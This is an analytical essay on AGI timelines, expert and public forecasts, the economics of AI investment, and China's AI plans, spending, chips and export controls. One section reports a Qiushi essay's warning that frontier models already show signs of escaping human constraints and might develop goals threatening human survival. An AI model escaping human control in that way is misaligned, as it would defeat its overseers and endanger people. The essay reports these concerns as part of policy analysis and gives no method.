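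OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A rise of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score would have given about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it in first place.

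Believers in recursive self-improvement would expect progress to be speeding up. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but point out that it is a single observation. Scores are also revised. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee analysed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That three-point revision is nearly half of Fable 5.2's lead over the line. More data should settle fairly soon whether progress is speeding up, since Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found in simulations that this kind of analysis reliably detects a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

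Faster hardware growth probably does not explain this. The new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The index has no score at which AGI begins. Its scale depends on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point gain does not necessarily mean the same increase in usefulness at 170 as at 130. A single score also hides differences between fields. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving their performance elsewhere.

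In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt per task. The best did well at coding and data analysis, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards, and all fell short on open-ended work such as designing an informative experiment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the two November models and four others, and again none met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a narrow sample, and Epoch set the pass mark itself, but the tasks are closer than benchmarks to the work that investors in AGI are paying for.

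### Modelling automated research

A straight-line extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will accelerate its own development. Suppose that AGI needs another 12 years of research at today's pace. If AI doubles researchers' speed every four years, they finish in about six and a half years. If it doubles their speed every two years, they finish in under five.

If AGI needs 24 years of research at the current pace instead of 12, but the pace doubles every two years, the extra work delays AGI by less than two years. Two forecasters can therefore disagree widely about how hard AGI is and still give similar dates, provided that they agree about the acceleration. Their dates can be decades apart if they disagree about the acceleration, as Jones and Tonetti do with most people who expect explosive growth.

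The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone would require. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

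In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone (the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

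These dates have moved both later and earlier. The group's scenario *AI 2027* put fully autonomous coding in 2027. The group then pushed that date back by several years before bringing it forward again, and a single quarterly update moved it by a year and a half. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but revisions of this size matter to an investor signing a 20-year contract.

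### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when AGI would arrive. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first survey in 2025.

The institute set a high bar. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. (A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

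The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Reports often omit this condition, which makes AGI sound nearer than the panel thinks. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| AGI by | If it comes this century | Overall |
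|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance is about one in five by 2039 and passes one half in the late 2050s. Even a one-in-five chance is significant for something that might transform the economy or end in catastrophe. The experts also disagreed a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than the laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

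Having panellists decide whether AGI has arrived avoids the need for a perfect test, but makes the results easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it treated an earlier question of this type. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to say that rapid progress has occurred may be quite sure that it will not occur and that those panellists will be mistaken, so their forecast does not mean that they give rapid progress a 25 percent chance.

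The panel seems to lean towards caution on near-term questions. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result made up most of that difference 18 days after the survey opened. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about AGI, because mastering the last few occupations could take much longer than solving mathematics problems. I still think 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early.

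### How the milestone moves the date

In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic expects its "country of geniuses" by that year. Altman has said that OpenAI's internal goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, though he says the company may fail to meet it, and a goal is not necessarily a forecast. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first predicted that AI research would be fully automated in early 2031, then leaned towards somewhat later dates.

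| Milestone | Who gave the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Country of geniuses" | Anthropic | By 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI (a goal) | March 2028 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Panel's superforecasters | 2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Panel's experts | 2030 |
| Better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Panel's superforecasters | 2047, if this century |
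| Better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Panel's experts | 2050, if this century |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from requiring AI to master every non-physical occupation. If there were 300 such occupations and AI had an independent 99 percent chance of mastering each one by some date, it would have only a 5 percent chance of mastering them all. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true figure would be far higher, but a single profession that AI had not mastered could delay the panel's AGI for years after AI had taken over programming. The limit on running costs and the need to convince a majority of the panel may delay it further.

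Some of the disagreement is real, however. Anthropic's "country of geniuses" would surely outperform most professionals, and the company expects it about two decades before the panel expects AGI. The dispute is largely over whether an Automated Coder would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI achieved certain results in AI research. Such conditional questions are more useful than asking again when AGI will arrive, because they can show people who agree about today's evidence where their forecasts diverge.

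A company that sells coding tools could earn a great deal from an Automated Coder in 2028. But an investor who values AGI at the wages of all office workers needs a system much closer to the panel's definition, and should not use Kokotajlo's date to predict when it will arrive.

### Why Anthropic's staff expect more than the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and American adults largely the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded and 39 percent of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

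A Nobel-level discovery is a less demanding test than the panel's AGI, because a system that produces a brilliant result in chemistry may still be unable to do accountancy. The staff's answer about discoveries is therefore compatible with the panel's answer about AGI.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes important differences between the two samples. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the pollster weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 employees answered an unweighted internal poll. Adults could choose "don't know", and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. The analysis left those answers out, so the 39 percent is more like 31 to 34 percent of all the adults asked. A repeat survey in September put the figure at 44 percent, so public opinion on this is not very settled.

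Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent, close to the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation. Korinek co-wrote Sacher's study, as did Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links argument. Nobody in either group had to forecast 17 percent growth directly, and people might have revised their answers if they had seen that number.

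Selection explains part of the gap. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer its poll. Who chose to answer is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If only half the staff had answered and all the others disagreed, the share of all staff who agreed would still be about 46 percent.

Financial interest tends to have the same effect. Employees who own shares have a reason to hope for AGI, and hope affects judgement even when nobody is trying to impress investors. But financial interest can't easily explain why both groups give similar answers about what AI can do now, since it could also lead employees to exaggerate current abilities.

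The third explanation, which Sacher and colleagues favour, is experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff say that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of the adults. Staff see better tools, use them more and may know about models that the company has not released. This gives them relevant information, but METR's programmers also had plenty of experience with AI when they misjudged whether it was making them faster. Experience with AI in software may also be a poor guide to its effects in hospitals and factories.

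In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The groups seem to disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, so their disagreement should shrink as the forecast dates approach. Anthropic could learn more by asking staff for forecasts that come due within a year and scoring them. If employees who work with unreleased models did better than those in legal or finance, inside knowledge would be the likely reason. If all departments were equally overconfident, selection or financial interest would be a more plausible explanation.

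### What the public wants, and how pollsters ask

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. A headline based on these results could say either that 89 percent were at least as concerned as excited or that 46 percent were at least as excited as concerned.

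The public was much more optimistic in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which 42 percent of members of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That survey sampled different people, but it also asked a different question, and a person can dislike chatbots in daily life and still expect AI to improve medicine. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports similarly mixed views. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100, although respondents expected AI to make the economy grow faster.

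Public support for regulating AI does not show whether people would accept more danger to stay ahead of China, which is the question that matters for the rivalry rationale. In late 2025 Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, and over 70 percent wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops, a finding that is more believable because it is unwelcome to the company that paid for the survey. But a government "role" could mean anything from requiring labels on chatbots to banning the training of new models, and respondents were not asked, as the question is reported, to weigh regulation against any drawback.

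In a hypothetical population, 45 percent of people would accept slower progress for the sake of safety whatever China did, 25 percent would accept it only if China accepted the same limits, and 30 percent would want speed in either case. Support for slower progress would be 45 percent if pollsters told respondents that China would not accept the same limits, and 70 percent if they said it would, even though nobody's views had changed.

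| Question (illustrative) | Favour going slower |
|---|---|
| Should the United States slow AI development to make it safer? | 45% to 70%, depending on what people assume about China |
| Should it do so even if China does not? | 45% |
| Should it do so if China agrees to the same limits? | 70% |

A supporter of racing could use the second question to report that most Americans put speed first, and a supporter of a treaty could use the third to report the opposite. Asking whether the United States should stay ahead of China would be even less informative, because nearly everyone in the example might say yes, including those who would give up the lead if keeping it were dangerous.

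The middle group matters most for policy. Its members see the race as a stag hunt, in which restraint makes sense if the other side also holds back. A fair poll would ask about China's behaviour separately, state the risks as well as the potential benefits, and specify how much development would slow. It would also have to avoid suggesting a date for AGI, because people who think it is two years away will interpret the question differently from those who think it is fanciful.

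### Five years or twenty-five

The earlier example assumed a $100 billion data centre, a $10 trillion payoff from AGI and a required return of 10 percent a year. If the payoff would come in five years, an investor who keeps a tenth of it breaks even at a 16 percent chance of AGI, even with no revenue from ordinary customers. If it would come in 25 years, it is worth about $920 billion today and a tenth of it is worth $92 billion, so the investor loses money even if AGI is certain. On the longer timeline, the prospect of AGI can still justify spending on research, but not on this year's chips.

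In that case, the argument for investment depends almost entirely on deployment. Ordinary customers must pay for each generation of equipment, and firms have time to reorganise. The benefits could still be large. The institute's experts give a 70 percent chance that by 2040, a decade before their median date for AGI, AI will matter at least as much as electricity. On a five-year timeline, deployment brings in revenue while developers wait for AGI. But a slow, expensive reorganisation around today's tools looks less attractive, because the next tools may require a different reorganisation or carry it out themselves.

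The rivalry rationale also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is five years away, the strong version is at least coherent, since a lead of one or two years might cover the decisive period. Over 25 years, a rival has time to train engineers, build its own chip industry and overtake more than once, so a short lead today is worth little in itself and only the modest version holds.

A longer timeline also makes restraint easier to sustain, as in the repeated version of RAND's game. With the earlier payoffs, equal ordinary returns and one-year rounds, countries that can punish cheating will hold back if the added danger of haste exceeds 4 when the average wait for AGI is five years. The threshold falls to 0.8 when the average wait is 25 years. But an agreement would then have to last much longer, through several changes of government in Washington.

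## What China's plans, spending and chips show

The rivalry rationale assumes that China would take the lead in AI if the United States slowed down. That depends on what China wants and how close it is to the United States. Even a country that badly wanted superintelligence might lack the chips to build it.

### What the government has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for China to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, with related industries worth ten times as much, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. A target for industry size makes sense for a government that wants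 AI in its factories, but it would be an odd way to measure progress towards AGI.

In August 2025 the State Council followed this with the AI+ initiative, which is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods and public administration. It aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. If officials count phones with built-in assistants, China could meet the 2027 target without changing how people work.

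China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, examines all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. The previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier research, while the new one concentrates on using it productively. In the annual work report, also from March 2026, the premier called for faster adoption of AI agents and promised support for open-source models.

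China's 15th Five-Year Plan gives AGI half a sentence. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, it calls for "exploring" development paths for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "exploring" as a hedge. The government may doubt that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

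The plan is much more forceful about chips. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The next section covers AI research, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China had a programme like the Manhattan Project for making its own chips, and that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The emphasis on chips fits Chan's view of China's aims, though a government that wanted AGI in ten years would also have to start with chips.

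### One term with two meanings

The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", because 通用 means "general-purpose" or "universal" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". In English, the first term suggests a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, while the second suggests a tool that does many different jobs, as a chatbot does.

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The believer points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 in spring 2023. The sceptic replies that a couple of months later an article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, used the term for systems that can do multiple tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry then included the term in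 a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the Metaverse. The projects in that round aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, when American developers were building clusters of 100,000.

The ambiguity also explains a disagreement about whether the 2026 wording is new. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objects that the same phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation. The phrase does appear in the 2017 plan, in a passage about mathematical models and theory, but the 2026 call to explore a path towards this kind of AI is more prominent.

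*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) argues that the meaning of 通用人工智能 has changed. The next sentence of the Five-Year Plan separately mentions 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models, so 通用人工智能 should now mean something beyond them. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because 通用 plainly means "general-purpose" in 通用大模型, and the drafters may have intended the same sense in both terms.

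### What the laboratories want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies are much less ambiguous about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has described research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave the AGI rationale almost word for word when he calculated that wages make up half of world output and that AGI able to do more than 80 percent of what people can do would therefore create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

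These statements deserve the same skepticism as American ones. Wu runs a company that sells computing power, and Zhipu's chief executive described his route to AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, is among those who disagree. He has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it.

American developers mostly expect AI to speed up AI research by writing code, while Qian finds that Chinese scientists more often describe a loop through the physical world. In this loop, a model predicts what will happen, a robot acts, and the result becomes training data. This is slower than a loop that runs entirely in software, because physical actions take time, but it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian thinks constraints, policy and sincere belief all helped to produce this view.

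Some Chinese developers are nevertheless doing what Americans would call early recursive self-improvement. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found over 100 new model designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but by November others did. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

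### Money

In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years for AI and other fields, including robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and drones. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, which was the largest such plan by a private Chinese company at the time. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than Alibaba's three-year total.

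The state's largest funds also have broad aims. A third round of the national chip fund raised $47 billion, and robots are a key target for a new $138 billion venture capital fund. A government worried about American sanctions and a shrinking workforce would have reason to fund chip factories and robots even if it didn't believe in AGI.

Dollar comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because some of what a data centre needs, including electricity, is easier to get in China. Chan reports that the country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of it was solar and wind, which run well below capacity on average, but it is still an advantage over the United States, where some developers wait years for a grid connection.

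### Chips

American export rules limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and the companies have turned to domestic suppliers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. In 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. In 2026 Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

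The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, though. If each Huawei chip did a fifth of the work of a current Nvidia chip, 750,000 of them would equal 150,000 of Nvidia's. American companies are building single data centres with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output grows faster. McGuire worked on technology controls in the Biden administration and made the estimate in an argument for keeping them, which is stronger if Huawei is weak. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since a strong Huawei is a reason to let Nvidia sell to China. Chan also expects Chinese chips to remain significantly behind Nvidia's,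 even though he wants Washington to shift its attention from export controls to other policies.

The main bottleneck is manufacturing. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older machines and print each layer in several passes. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. The chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

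### How far behind Chinese models are

Chan puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Chinese commentators point to narrower gaps. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for a Chinese reading society, reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou also cites a test of finding software flaws on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou selected results that favour Chinese models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Even so, China could not have achieved these results if it were years behind.

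The lag is surprisingly small given the difference in spending. If computing power and efficiency together improve fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation about Anthropic's scenarios, a six-month lag corresponds to only about a fourfold gap in the two combined. Chan attributes the small lag to more efficient models, as well as to the smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation that Anthropic complains of. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve their next model.

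If Chinese laboratories learned mainly through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, they could catch up during an American pause but would then have nothing left to copy. Chan thinks that distillation helps only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories make real innovations of their own, which American researchers recognise. If so, Chinese progress would probably slow during a pause but not stop, and the United States could lose its lead if the pause lasted much longer than China's lag, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race.

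### Adoption in factories, offices and the army

China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. But China also has far more factory workers, and many of these robots repeat one programmed movement, so the figures are a better measure of automation than of AI. Humanoid robots are closer to what the planners want. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on assembly lines. Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee success.

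China has no clear lead in using AI in offices. A McKinsey survey cited by CSIS found that 56 percent of organisations surveyed in Greater China used AI commercially, compared with 57 percent in North America. Chinese local governments have been quick to experiment with AI. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek became famous, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on the company's models to help officials with documents and public enquiries.

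Chinese models are also spreading abroad. Their developers publish the weights, and total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now exceed those of American models. If China's government believed that the best model confers a decisive advantage, it would be unlikely to let companies give such models away. But publishing is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and the company can stop once it takes the lead.

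China's armed forces also want AI. The Five-Year Plan prioritises what the People's Liberation Army calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information, according to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence. Reuters reported in 2025 that army tenders had begun to mention DeepSeek's models. Better drones and faster targeting matter in a war over Taiwan whether or not anyone builds AGI, so purchases like these support the modest version of the rivalry rationale but are weak evidence for the strong version.

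### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chan, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Ó hÉigeartaigh all think China is mainly pursuing the adoption of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the story that China is racing to be largely an American one. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames that story for making co-operation with China unthinkable to many in Washington.

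The strongest opposing account is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). In its interpretation, the government sees frontier research and adoption as parts of one strategy, in which adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology and open the way to AGI. It cites Xi Jinping's April 2025 instruction to the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and a series of local programmes with 通用人工智能 in their names.

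Some of those programmes are convincing evidence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two ministries, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI research. A contest for business applications in Inner Mongolia is not convincing evidence, and "general-purpose AI" would be a more natural translation of its name. The Jamestown account also treats the AI+ initiative's targets for agents as targets for "applied AGI", without showing that those agents count as AGI.

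ChinaTalk's debate matches the believer's main claims with replies, and later events have tested some of them.

| The believer's claim | The sceptic's reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The top leadership endorsed AGI in 2023 | The term meant AI that can do many tasks | The 2026 plan proposes to "explore" paths to it |
| Company founders say AGI is their goal | Baidu's chief disagrees, and investors want quick profits | Laboratories now discuss self-improvement openly |
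| Xi and the premier met DeepSeek's founder | Hardware firms got the best seats, and the resulting policy was about applications | The 2026 work report again stresses adoption |
| The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan | The money is spread over five years and many industries | A new state venture fund favours robots |
| China would build giant clusters if it had the chips | It added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, often underused centres | Huawei and Cambricon planned 1.25 million more for 2026 |

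ChinaTalk sides with the sceptic in the debate, particularly on government policy, but warns that the arguments date from early 2025. Its better point is that China should not be treated as a single actor, because some founders hope to build AGI, officials want practical results, and investors waver.

China has no state programme to build AGI, as sceptics often mention, but neither does the United States. Private companies run the American race, mostly with private money. DeepSeek and Zhipu have aims much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less to spend. The Chinese government's preference for adoption shows that it is not paying for a race, but a Chinese company could still reach AGI, and the state could take control of the result.

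The government could also change its mind. Trivium China notes that agents became popular only months before the Five-Year Plan included them. The investor Allen Zhu called believers in AGI delusional, but about a year later said that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. Qian describes the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is near), so it might yet be convinced. New chip factories would still take years to build, but the government could much more quickly gather the chips that China already has.

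### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

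According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The translation is uncertain here too, because some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence, without the self-improving loop implied by "intelligence explosion".

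The warning takes up one sentence, and the essay does not call for slowing AI development. The rest of the essay deals with deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the exclusion of poorer countries. It criticises unnamed states for repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Its proposals include keeping AI under human control at all times, but it recommends starting international co-operation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

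ChinaTalk's believer argued that Chinese worries about extinction imply a belief in transformative AI, since people don't fear what they think is impossible. By that reasoning, the essay shows that powerful AI is now a respectable subject in the party. It does not show that the party wants to build it first, and a government that took the danger seriously would have a reason not to. The essay also suits China's diplomacy, which presents the country as a responsible international partner, so it is weaker evidence of private fear than a secret memorandum would be.

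Two months earlier, Chinese officials had rejected American alarm as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks all along. Officials can object to an American campaign and still worry about losing control of AI.

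### What documents cannot show about secret programmes

A government secretly building AGI would not announce it in a Five-Year Plan, just as the American budget did not mention an atomic bomb in 1943. If published plans would look the same with or without a secret programme, the fact that they don't mention one is not evidence either way.

China's Five-Year Plans are fairly good evidence against a national crash programme but poor evidence against a small secret one. The plans shape the budgets and careers of officials throughout the country, so a mobilisation that needed many provinces and companies would be hard to organise without signals in public documents. A small programme, with a few hundred researchers and an existing data centre, would not need such signals.

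A laboratory could also make a breakthrough openly and then stop disclosing its work. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three ways China might handle a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Its developer might release it, officials might give access to ministries and trusted companies first, or laboratories and ministries might keep it to themselves while outsiders hear only rumours. In the third case, benchmarks of published models would understate China's capabilities, just as they miss the unreleased models of American companies.

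Large-scale training is harder to hide than a policy because it needs chips, electricity and cooling in one place, and researchers who stop publishing. ChinaTalk would revise its verdict if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their public tone. Anyone running a secret programme would keep their public tone the same, so foreign analysts would learn more from where the chips go than from the wording of the next plan.

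## Policy dispute: selling AI chips to China

Almost everyone in Washington who argues about selling AI chips to China says the United States should lead in AI, but they disagree about what it should lead in. A speaker can appeal to all three rationales at once, but an official must approve or refuse each licence application, and the rationales support different decisions. The dispute can therefore show which assumption changes the decision, though not how common each view is.

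### From the first controls to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Earlier rules had mostly singled out particular companies. The administration tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Nvidia designed weaker chips that the rules still allowed, first the H800 and then the H20. In January 2025, the departing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

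The new administration also reversed its policy on Nvidia's chip sales to China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for stock it could not sell, and in July it let sales resume. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Blackwell, the company's best. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

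CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* reports that no H200s had reached China by May 2026, because the Communist Party restricted purchases. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. Nvidia went on to sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

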